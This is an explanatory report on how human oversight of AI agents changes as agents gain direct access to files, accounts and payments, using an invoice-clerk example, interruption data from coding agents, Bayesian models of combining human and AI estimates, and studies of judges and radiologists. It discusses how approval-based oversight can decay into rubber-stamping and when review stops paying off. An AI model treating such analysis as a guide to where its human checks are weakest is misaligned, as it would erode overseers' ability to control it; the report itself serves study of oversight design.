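# What happens to human oversight roles once AI gains direct access to the world

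## What human overseers do and why direct access matters

Human overseers approve, monitor or stop what an AI system does. Their work matters more now that companies and private users run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks through software tools and online accounts. An overseer may be a specialist such as a radiologist, but is often whoever gave the agent its task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents ask their users for permission as they go, which makes every user an overseer too. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that such supervision will spread to a wider range of people and to less critical tasks.

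### One payment, four functions

In October 2025, for example, the finance-software company Ramp launched agents for coding supplier invoices (assigning each to the right account in the books), approving them and processing the payment. Bramwell (2025) reported in *Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents* that the system could take an invoice through all these steps in as few as three clicks.

A company that buys such a system might receive an $8,000 invoice from a packaging supplier. The agent matches it to a purchase order and drafts the payment. A clerk remembers that a fifth of the boxes arrived crushed and that the supplier's manager agreed over the phone to take $1,600 off, so she supplies that context to the agent. She checks the bank details on the invoice against the ones on file, then authorises the payment with a click, using a power the company gave her. She also answers for the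 outcome, so if the money turns out to have gone to a fraudster, the finance director will want an explanation from her.

One person usually performs all four functions, but they can easily be divided among several people. Someone in the warehouse could report the crushed boxes without power over payments. An outside auditor checks but does not authorise anything. The finance director answers for thousands of payments he never saw.

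In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that a person in an automated decision might fill, and urge regulators to be clear about which of them they want. According to a summary of the paper, the "corrective" role covers both fixing factual errors and tailoring a general recommendation to a specific situation. This report separates the two, because an agent with better access to a company's records takes over much of the tailoring but may still make factual errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes the task itself from a layer of oversight around it, in which people monitor, decide and intervene, and notes that a radiologist using a diagnostic system works in both. By this distinction, supplying context is part of the task, and the clerk's other three functions are part of the oversight.

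### Context, private information and direct access

Context means facts about a particular case, place, organisation or person that affect which action is right and are not in the system's training data. The supplier's contract and the phone call about the boxes are both context. Private information is context that one party to a decision has and the other lacks. The phone call stays private to the clerk as long as nobody writes it down. The contract was also private to her before the software could open the folder it was in. An agent can have private information too, such as details of the supplier's pricing that it found in four years of invoices and that no clerk remembers.

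Direct access is an AI system's ability to observe and act through its own tools, accounts, sensors or machines, without a person relaying information or carrying out steps. AI systems have gained it gradually. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), described a demonstration of Operator, an OpenAI agent that bought concert tickets but handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. A year later, Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) discussed agents that use passwords, alter data and even transfer funds. The business-software company SAP advertises an agent that picks up payment requests from emails and documents and triggers the payment. Ramp advertises agents that give the approver context by summarising the vendor's history, the contract terms and earlier bills, then recommend approval or further review.

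Part of the clerk's old job was an intermediary role, which means standing between a user and a system and passing on requests, information or actions. Telephone operators did this until callers could dial for themselves. Direct access removes the need for relaying, but it doesn't give the agent authority that the company has withheld or make the agent something a finance director can discipline. Checking, authorising and answering for the results therefore seem unaffected.

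Relins and Birks (2026) give a serious reason to doubt this in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. They look at police officers who work with narrow tools, such as one that produces a risk score. The officer adds context, weighs the tool's known strengths and weaknesses, applies professional judgement and takes responsibility, which is close to the clerk's four functions. Relins and Birks argue that this works because the officer doesn't have to redo the tool's calculations, only decide whether the score makes sense given everything else he knows. But a general-purpose model writes the whole analysis that the officer would have written. To find a mistake in it, he must already know the right answer or work it out himself, so the model saves him no work.

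So the checking depended on context. How far this applies elsewhere depends on the kind of work. Relins and Birks have in mind summaries and narrative assessments, which have no single correct version. An account number, by contrast, either matches or doesn't, and the clerk can always ring the supplier. But a clerk whose only source on an invoice is the agent's own summary can check little more than whether the summary is internally consistent.

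### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when an AI system's action or decision takes effect only after a person approves it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in nearly the same way. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They distinguish the two by asking whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If the packaging payment waits in a queue until the clerk approves it, she is a gate. If it goes out at five o'clock unless she stops it, she is a switch, even though her screen may look almost the same. Baum and Laux think the move from "acts if the human approves" to "acts unless the human vetoes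 in time" is a change of kind, whereas older scales of automation treat it as one more step. The example supports their view, because when the clerk is ill, a company that uses her as a gate makes no payments, while one that uses her as a switch makes them all.

A person on the loop need not be watching when the agent acts. Baum and Laux include in this role a reviewer who checks last month's payments and adjusts how the agent will handle the next batch, and a manager who sets limits in advance and revises them based on experience. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance.

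Some of the confusion around these phrases comes from their history. Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person was there to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorised the use of force; and to machine learning, where people's feedback trained the model. Someone who defends keeping a human in the loop may have any of these roles in mind.

### Complements and substitutes

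Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers it. Whether a person and an AI system are complements depends on what the person does, as some invented figures for the clerk illustrate.

Suppose the agent drafts 100 payments a day and gets four wrong, and each wrong payment costs the company $500. Its residual error rate, the share of cases still wrong after its own checks, is 4%. The clerk reads every draft and catches three of the four errors, which saves $1,500 a day. The verification cost, meaning the time and money needed to establish that the work is right, is her daily pay of $400. The company then installs a better agent that gets only one payment in 100 wrong. The clerk still catches three-quarters of the errors, but her checking now saves an average of $375 a day, which is less than her pay. If the volume of work stays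 fixed, a more accurate agent is therefore a substitute for the clerk's checking.

Authorising can instead become more valuable. Suppose company policy requires a signature on every payment, one clerk can sign 100 a day, and the new agent can draft 300. Signing is now the bottleneck task, the step that limits the output of the whole process. A second clerk, who would have been idle under the old agent, can now release another 100 payments a day. The agent has made clerks more valuable, so the two are complements. The extra value comes entirely from the policy, so most of it could disappear overnight if the company waives signatures on bills under $1,000.

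The Stanford Digital Economy Lab suggests measuring the value of human involvement directly, as the change in performance from one more minute of human time. It expects people to help most when a task can be split into steps and people and models differ in how well they do them.

### The question

If overseers no longer need to supply context, do their other tasks of checking, authorising and answering for the outcome justify the role? If so, for whom, and for how long?

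"For whom" matters because the party that pays the overseer is often not the party that the overseer protects. The $500 in the example fell on the clerk's employer, who will count it. If a mistake instead harms a patient, or leaves a small supplier unpaid for a month, the employer may drop the role even though its benefits to everyone combined still exceed its cost. Conversely, an approval click can benefit a vendor by shifting blame to the user, whether or not the user ever catches a mistake. Data & Society quotes OpenAI's assurance to users of its agent that "you're always in control", and reads it as casting the user as the responsible party.

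The answer also changes over time, because each generation of systems changes the residual error rate, the effort needed for verification, and people's fallback skill, which is their ability to do the task or catch the error when the AI system fails. An oversight role that is worthwhile this year may stop being so because the agent has improved or because the overseer's skills have declined.

### Three outcomes that look alike

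Predictions about overseers often talk past each other because "the human stays" and "the human goes" each cover several situations.

The human oversight role may disappear, leaving nobody to approve, watch or review payments. Ramp describes "zero-touch" accounts payable as its vision, but in the version it released in April 2026, the customer's staff still reviewed what the agent had processed.

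Human oversight may survive in name only, with a person still clicking to approve decisions but no longer exercising any judgement. Baum and Laux say that someone who rubber-stamps every decision is in the loop but is not an overseer, a term they reserve for people with the preparation and the position to intervene. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) cites a 2020 warning by Koulu that the human in the loop could become an "empty procedural shell", and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns of oversight that turns into a signature. This outcome is easy to miss from outside because the job title, salary and approval log look the same as before. An auditor could reveal it by adding a false invoice to the queue and checking whether the reviewer approves it.

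Alternatively, the clerk may stop approving each bill and instead decide which suppliers the agent may pay, handle the cases it flags, or thoroughly review fifty random payments a month. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar approach. Because people cannot approve every action in a long chain, it would require human decisions at points chosen according to risk and reversibility, with fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would keep a person in the loop above a certain value and have people monitor the rest. It also notes that people who review only aggregate performance see harm to an individual late.

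When human oversight shifts to a different task, not all the overseers keep their jobs. Suppose twelve clerks at a company used to approve bills, and now two audit samples instead. Someone studying safety would correctly report that oversight has moved from approval to auditing, while someone studying employment would correctly report that ten people have lost their jobs.

### Two opening positions

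Some writers expect people to keep a role in oversight because human judgement and accountability will continue to complement AI. Smith (2026), in *Your future job will be to keep AI on task*, argues that people will always be comparatively good at knowing what they want. Tuncdogan and Acar (2023), in *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job*, expected AI to take every job eventually, with the job of telling it what people want as the last to go. Crootof and colleagues emphasise that people can see when a rule ought to bend, or consider a factor that a machine lacks or treats as out of scope. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) advises company boards to ask whether their overseer can out-think the system when it matters. The law can also require a human role, whatever the technology can do. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy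 systems* (2026), a practitioner in defence surveillance described national rules that require human responsibility for lethal decisions.

The other camp regards "human in the loop" as a passing stage. The essay *Nothing to Check* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said on a New York Times podcast in early 2026 that software engineering was in its "centaur phase" and that this "may be very brief". In chess, a centaur is a human and a machine playing as a team, which is useful only until the machine plays better alone. UX Tigers, a site about user-experience design, distinguishes agency, which is choosing what to do, from judgement about how to do it and whether the result is good. It argues that the value of human judgement is falling fast and warns that meddling can make the result worse, but says agency still matters for now. Nearly all the practitioners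 in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* treated a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a shift to a human on the loop.

Companies with something to sell speak on both sides, so their forecasts deserve less weight. The arguments are better than the forecasts, and the case for people staying rests on two of them. The first, Smith's, is about context, because what a person wants is private information. It weakens to the extent that agents can learn people's wants from their messages, purchases and corrections. Tuncdogan and Acar accept this, writing that no job is left once a computer understands people completely. The second is accountability, which greater access to files doesn't weaken, because an agent still can't lose a licence or pay damages.

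But accountability may not require a person at the approval step. A finance director can answer for a company's payments without knowing about the packaging invoice. The clerk's approval adds to accountability only if courts, insurers and customers insist that somebody actually looked at the invoice, and in that case it remains valuable however good the agent becomes.

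## How AI systems get context, and what people still supply

The clerk in the packaging example told the agent about some crushed boxes and a phone call. How much people still need to tell an agent depends on which channels it can use to observe the world and whether any channel can carry the missing context.

### The channels

AI systems first got context from text that users typed. Someone who wanted a chatbot's help with an internet bill had to copy out the charges, describe the contract and paste in the provider's last email. With an agent, the user may need to type little more than the goal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the programming agent Claude Code. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt set off around ten actions, such as reading a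 file or running a command.

Ordinary consumers can now open many other channels to AI, as two personal agents launched in September 2026 show. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes Dots, OpenAI's assistants inside ChatGPT, which browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user gives them. Meta's rival agent, Muse, does similar work from its own computer in the cloud.

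Connected files and databases spare the user from looking things up. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an employee asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent hasn't been given the cap, so it asks whether to fetch the policy from the company's shared drive. The employee says yes, where she would once have found the policy and typed out the relevant rule herself. The news site iAfrica reports that some ChatGPT subscribers in the United States can also link accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions, so they don't have to type in the figures.

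People used to have to tell an AI system when something in their email or calendar needed attention. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot, which is an always-on AI agent, will catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or spot a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that users choose whether the agent may only read their email or also send it. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that dots will soon have their own email addresses, so a user could copy one into a conversation as she would a colleague.

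AI agents can use a browser to reach services that offer no direct connection for software. The agent that OpenAI launched in July 2025 asked users to log in themselves. Since December 2, 2026, ChatGPT dots have been able to sign in with a user's saved passwords. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). People have also taken over when agents struggled with drop-down menus, changing layouts and the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out, as in the experiments behind *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026).

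Purchasing accounts remove the need to type card details. Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet that issues a one-time card number, so the agent never handles the real one. Muse still asks the user for approval before it buys something or sends an email, although Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* adds that the agent completes some "low-risk" tasks without asking.

AI systems have been slower to gain access to cameras and other sensors. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* lists health and smart-home apps among those Muse can connect to, and Meta says the agent is coming soon to its AI glasses. Until people wear such glasses all day, somebody has to point the camera. In the expense example, the agent transcribes photographs of receipts, but the traveller has to take them.

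A robot could in principle go to the warehouse and count the crushed boxes. According to Anthropic's index of how well today's robots perform job tasks in the United States, robots can do about 75% of physical tasks, though usually only under restricted conditions. They compete with people on cost in only 0.3% of these tasks, so sending a person is usually still cheaper.

An agent may ask a person to gather information for it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Claude Code stops on its own, it does so 21% of the time to gather diagnostic information or test results. This reverses the old intermediary role, because the agent decides what it needs to know and the person fetches it. An agent with a payment account could also hire a stranger to get information, though there is little evidence yet on how often that happens.

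### Five kinds of context

With direct access, people connect an AI system to a source of information once instead of repeatedly telling it what the source contains. This quickly reduces the need for people to supply context where one connection covers thousands of later cases, but does so slowly where each case needs a new observation or decision. Context can be divided here into five kinds: recorded facts that the system isn't connected to, physical facts that nobody has recorded, tacit know-how, permissions and credentials, and what the person wants.

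The supplier's contract is a recorded fact, so once the company gives the agent access to the folder, nobody needs to describe the contract again, for this invoice or any other. People who relay recorded facts are therefore the easiest to bypass, and they keep this role mostly because companies have been slow to connect agents to their records.

It is hard to say precisely how slowly firms are connecting AI to their own context. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) lists a better understanding of organisational context as part of the next phase of business use. SaaStr, a site for software companies, interprets OpenAI's findings as showing that one in four organisations paying for ChatGPT Enterprise had not switched on the connectors to their own data. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top 10% of firms by AI use generate 8.3 times as much output per active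 user as typical firms, and also make more use of features that link agents to company context and tools.

This is some evidence that missing context limits what businesses get from AI, but it is weaker than it looks. Firms that find AI useful for other reasons have more cause to connect their data, so causation could run in either direction. Output per user measures volume rather than value, and OpenAI sells both the output and the connectors. Even if the limit is real, in a quarter of those organisations part of it was a setting that nobody had turned on, and employees who are useful as intermediaries only while that setting is off are unlikely to keep that role for long.

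The crushed boxes are different because there was no file to open. A camera over the loading bay would record damaged deliveries, and it would probably pay for itself at a warehouse that takes two hundred deliveries a day, but it wouldn't at a site that takes one a month. Direct access will therefore spread unevenly even within this kind of context, starting in busy, repetitive places. AI may get direct access to conversations sooner than to objects. OpenAI is working on help from dots during live meetings, and an agent that had listened to the clerk's call would know about the $1,600.

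Tacit know-how is what people can do but can't fully explain. An experienced clerk may feel that an invoice looks wrong before she can say why. Connecting an agent to the company's systems doesn't directly give it this skill, but it might learn to imitate her judgment from records of her past decisions, and four years of payments she queried would provide many examples.

Anthropic's study of expertise provides the best figures on how much such knowledge helps. Claude rated each user's command of the task from novice to expert. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, backed by evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. These comparisons hold the type of work and its estimated value constant.

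Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate users, so working knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than mastery. But the expertise ratings depended partly on how precisely users framed their instructions, and know-how that someone can put into an instruction is no longer fully tacit. A model also rated both expertise and outcome from the same transcript, so a smooth session could have made the user look more expert than they were.

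Permissions and credentials are unusual items on the list. Muse uses stored passwords without being able to see them, so the user has to supply each one only once. But someone has to grant a permission before an agent can find or use it, and the user can't always grant it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. With direct access, people only have to set up, renew and occasionally revoke permissions and credentials, but some of that work will remain unless someone also gives the agent the power to grant permissions.

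What the person wants is the hardest case, and it is easier to judge after seeing how often people still need to step in.

### How often people step in

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the largest attempt to measure this. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) made by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. It also uses data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The study compares tasks of different complexity across about 500,000 of these sessions, and uses samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns to find out why people and the agent stopped the work. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next halt.) Claude did all the classification.

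People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of the sampled human interruptions. When the agent stopped on its own, it was to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%.

These are shares of interruptions, which are uncommon. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. If both groups interrupted for the same reasons, people did so to supply missing context or a correction in only two or three of every hundred turns. They supply more context and corrections in ordinary follow-up messages, which don't count as interruptions.

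Experienced users also let the agent run more freely. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all its actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in strategy from approving each step to watching and interrupting, or, in this report's terms, from in the loop to on the loop. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions, and some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people changing a default they disliked. In August 2026, an automated check replaced the permission prompts as the default on most plans.

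In the wider sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", a much looser standard than a person approving each action before it takes effect. The 73% figure is an upper bound, since Anthropic found that Claude sometimes inferred human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

The study has other limits. It covers one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026, and software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls. Programmers can check code by running it, which makes an agent easier to supervise than it would be in law or medicine. Because the study sampled single calls, tasks with long chains of actions count for more. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data. A customer's staff may also review an agent's work later, which Anthropic can't see.

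Later data confirm some of this but contradict Anthropic's report that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, mostly with Claude Code, from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. The agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. These developers are early adopters and may be fussier than most, but their behaviour suggests that counting interruptions misses most of what people supply.

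*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) helps show how often missing context causes coding agents to fail. The paper examines 20,574 sessions, including an earlier batch from SWE-chat, and uses a model to sort 16,118 breakdowns by cause. In 15% of breakdowns, the instruction was unclear or incomplete, so the agent lacked context that the user had. In another 11%, the agent acted before gathering enough information about the project, and in 4% it lost track of something it had already learned. The largest group, 36%, were failures to follow a clear instruction. In 27%, the cause wasn't clear from the log.

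About half of the breakdowns involved context that the agent already had or could have looked up, so more access would not have prevented them. Anthropic's 32% combines "missing technical context" with "corrections", and judging by Tang and colleagues' figures, corrections may be the larger part. The sorting was rough, since even the two human judges agreed on the cause only 65% of the time, but a fair amount of error would still not close the gap between 15% and one half. Much of what looks like people giving agents information is therefore people checking the agents' work. Consistent with this, breakdowns per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while violations of users' explicit constraints became a larger share of those that remained.

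### Can an agent work out what a person wants?

Smith expects people to remain better than AI at knowing what they want. The makers of personal agents are betting otherwise, at least for small things. Meta says Muse can turn a recipe video a user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and remember her friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says a dot starts with what ChatGPT remembers about the user, then learns how she likes to work.

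These are companies describing their own products, but there is a little independent evidence that software can answer for a user. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a team of agents translated six programs from one programming language into another. When they got stuck, their questions went first to a software stand-in for the user. It settled 96 of 125 questions (77%) and passed the other 29 to the person, who spent about five minutes on each. Ten of the 29 were requests to clarify what the task expected. This is a favourable case, though. A translated program should do whatever the original did, so most questions about what the user wants can be answered from the original, whereas a task like planning a dinner party has no original to consult.

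Claude Code users' responses to single actions are easier to predict than their responses to whole plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action, so software that always guessed "yes" would nearly always match their answer. It might not match their wishes, since Anthropic suspects that many of them click without reading. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task, even though by then it has their request and can read the project. Some of those rejections surely correct technical mistakes, but the rate still suggests that a project's files don't fully record what its user wants.

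One reason people still have to supply context is that they haven't made some choices yet, so an agent couldn't find those choices even with access to everything they've written. Tang and colleagues point out that developers rarely give a complete specification at the start, and often change direction once they see what the agent has produced. In Anthropic's February study, 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements.

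Suppose Muse is drafting the guest list for that dinner. It can see that the host's brother came to the last five dinners, and that he and the host haven't exchanged a message since June. An agent with enough information about her might correctly predict that she will leave him out. She may still want to be asked, because the question would make her think about whether to end the quarrel. In its advice on trustworthy agents, Anthropic similarly distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle.

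So a person's wishes are a lasting exception, but a narrower one than Smith suggests. Agents can already infer many routine preferences and will get better at it. A person still has to say what she wants in unfamiliar cases and when she has changed her mind, and she keeps the right to overrule even an accurate prediction. That right is a matter of authority rather than information, so it belongs with authorising. None of this needs to take much of her time, and how much her extra information improves the decision is a separate question.

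The exception also concerns the person whose wishes count, who is often not the overseer. The packaging clerk doesn't decide how generous the company should be to a supplier that damages its goods. She knows what the finance director would want and passes it on. An agent that is unsure can message the finance director.

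## When a person's extra information improves an AI decision

An AI agent with wide access can still lack a fact that somebody nearby knows. The psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case in 1954. A formula uses a professor's age, habits and temperament to predict, with say 90% confidence, that he will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

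Meehl mostly favoured statistical formulas, though people often cite his broken-leg example in defence of human judgement. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which cites a review of 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with statistical ones. The experts were more accurate in no more than 5% of the studies.

The broken leg is unusual because nobody doubts it, it settles the question almost by itself, and it is too rare for the formula's designer to have included it. Most of what people know about a case is much weaker evidence. If a formula is right 90% of the time, overriding it improves the results only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the observer picks, and it would be wrong in only one in ten cases picked at random. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free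 to overrule a formula find too many exceptions.

An agent that could read the professor's messages would probably know about the broken leg too. The observer's knowledge helps only if the agent doesn't have it and she can tell a broken leg, which should change the prediction, from a sprained ankle, which may not.

### Precision and overlap

Whether two judgements are better than one depends on how good each is and how much they rely on the same facts. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, there are many small, independent clues about an unknown quantity. The person has seen some of them and the AI system has processed some, perhaps including a few of the same ones. More clues make an estimate more precise, meaning that it tends to be closer to the truth. Formally, precision is one divided by the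 variance of the error. Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

When a person's evidence overlaps little with an AI system's, two weak opinions can be valuable together. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system, working from different evidence, each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one opinion is available and it is positive, the chance that the patient has the disease is only 6.5%, because healthy people vastly outnumber sick ones. If both opinions are positive, the chance is 83.1%. A doctor who would treat only when the chance is above 50% therefore needs both opinions.

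But if both opinions rest on the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second adds little. Treating them as independent anyway is called correlation neglect, and the model gives its cost. Let p be the precision of the general knowledge that everyone starts with, h the precision of the person's clues and a that of the AI's. The expected squared error is 1/(p + h) for the person alone and 1/(p + a) for the AI alone. For a person who combines the two and ignores the overlap, it is

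1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a.

The first term is the error she would make if the clues really were separate. The second is the penalty for overlap.

In an invented example, the packaging clerk and the agent are both estimating how much to deduct for a damaged delivery. She has ten clues and the agent has twelve, including four that they share. Each clue adds 0.1 to precision, and p is 1. Then the company lets the agent read her emails and call transcripts, which gives it all eighteen clues.

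| Expected squared error (lower is better) | Before access | After access |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent alone | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Clerk combines both and ignores the overlap | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Best possible use of all the clues | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Before the agent has access, even a careless combination of its estimate and the clerk's is better than either one alone. Afterwards, the clerk makes the agent's estimate worse by mixing in her own, because she counts ten clues twice. The best she can do is accept the agent's figure. Access has put the same eighteen clues in one place, so nobody has to guess which ones overlap.

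In the general model, the AI's advice always helps a person who ignores overlap if λ is below one half. If λ is above one half, advice from a weak AI makes her decisions worse than if she had decided alone. Above a higher limit, which is three-quarters when p equals h, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone than to combine the two. Whatever the overlap, a sufficiently precise AI does best without her. Amin and colleagues emphasise that this result assumes people never learn to use the advice better. Someone who weighed every clue correctly could never make the decision worse.

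In the model, overlap (λ) is roughly constant within a field as long as the AI draws on the same pool of sources. Amin and colleagues note that new sensors or other new kinds of input could change it. Direct access provides such inputs, and it can move λ in either direction. Reading the clerk's emails raises it. Reading four years of invoices that nobody remembers lowers it, because the agent learns things the clerk doesn't know, but her own information becomes no more useful to the agent. To judge whether she is still worth consulting, the company needs to know what share of her clues the agent lacks. In the example, that share fell from six in ten to none.

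### What a review is worth before and after access

The model leaves out the person's time, which a second invented example includes. An AI system proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. It blocks 30 of these itself and blocks no good ones. A reviewer reads the remaining 970. Using context that only she has, she catches 15 of the 20 remaining harmful actions, but she also blocks 19 good ones by mistake. Each review counts as a loss of 1 unit and each wrong block as a loss of 5.

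Her work therefore costs 1,065 units (970 plus 95) and prevents 15 harmful actions, so it is worthwhile if a harmful action costs more than 71 units on average. The system then gains direct access to most of her context.

| | Before access | After access |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions the AI blocks | 30 | 48 |
| Actions left to review | 970 | 952 |
| Harmful actions the reviewer catches | 15 of 20 | 1 of 2 |
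| Good actions she wrongly blocks | 19 | 19 |
| Cost of reviewing | 1,065 | 1,047 |
| Harm per action at which review breaks even | 71 | 1,047 |

The break-even point has risen almost fifteenfold, although her work costs nearly the same. It rose mostly because there are fewer errors to find. If she could still catch three-quarters of them, or 1.5 on average, the break-even point would be 698. The rest of the rise comes from her lower catch rate, which falls to one half because she no longer has special context.

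Suppose each review costs $4, as it did for the clerk who checked 100 payments for $400 a day. Review then breaks even if a harmful action costs the company $284 before the AI has direct access, or $4,188 afterwards. If the typical mistake is a $1,600 overpayment for crushed boxes, the company should review every payment before the AI has access and stop afterwards. If the typical mistake sends $50,000 to a fraudster, the company should keep the reviewer in both cases.

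A company can also lower the threshold by reviewing less. Suppose it knows that both remaining harmful actions are among the 100 largest payments. The reviewer reads only those, catches one and wrongly blocks two, at a total cost of 110 units. Review is now worthwhile if a harmful action costs more than 110 units, not far above the original 71. This works only if someone can predict where the errors will be. The figures may also overstate the reviewer's performance, since people who seldom find mistakes tend to look less carefully. The calculation also counts all harm equally, even if some of it falls on people outside the company.

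### People who have extra facts and misuse them

In both examples, the person's extra information helps because she knows how to use it. Researchers have tested this with judges who set bail and with radiologists, and found that in both groups, most had useful information but did not make full use of it.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based formula scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. By law, the judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. They overrode the formula in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

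A simple comparison of outcomes would be misleading. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody knows whether he would have missed one if released. A strict judge would also look better than a lenient one just by releasing fewer people. Angelova and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how the people a judge detained would have behaved. To account for strictness, they compared each judge with the formula set to release the same share of defendants.

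On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the formula would have done, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random. The *Review of Economic Studies* version (2025) has the same main results.

The good and bad judges used the formula's inputs in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the worse ones attached more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, and this made their decisions no more accurate.

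The successful 10% of judges are the best evidence in these studies for keeping a person with private information, but it would be hard to build an oversight system around them. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify who is in this group, and age, politics and experience give little clue. The information these judges had was also private only in the sense that the formula didn't use it. Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that mentioned such things as homelessness and signs of mental illness. A language model could read the whole report, but this study doesn't show whether it would use those details as well as the best judges did.

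The radiology experiment tested extra information more directly, because the researchers controlled when radiologists received it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays of past patients. In some rounds they saw only the X-ray. In others they also got the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that had never been given clinical histories. Most of the conditions the radiologists assessed have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

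The clinical history brought the radiologists 4.0% closer to the specialists' verdict. The AI's predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, although the AI by itself was more accurate than 78% of them. Their answers did move noticeably towards the AI's, but this made them more accurate when the AI's prediction was a confident "nothing wrong" and less accurate when the prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

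Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, even though both came from the same image. The second mistake can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition is rare and the AI puts its probability at 30%. That is above the base rate, so it looks like evidence for the condition. But a radiologist who has already seen a suspicious patch on the image would have expected the AI to give a higher figure, so 30% should lower her estimate. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, where correct reasoning would on average have lowered them.

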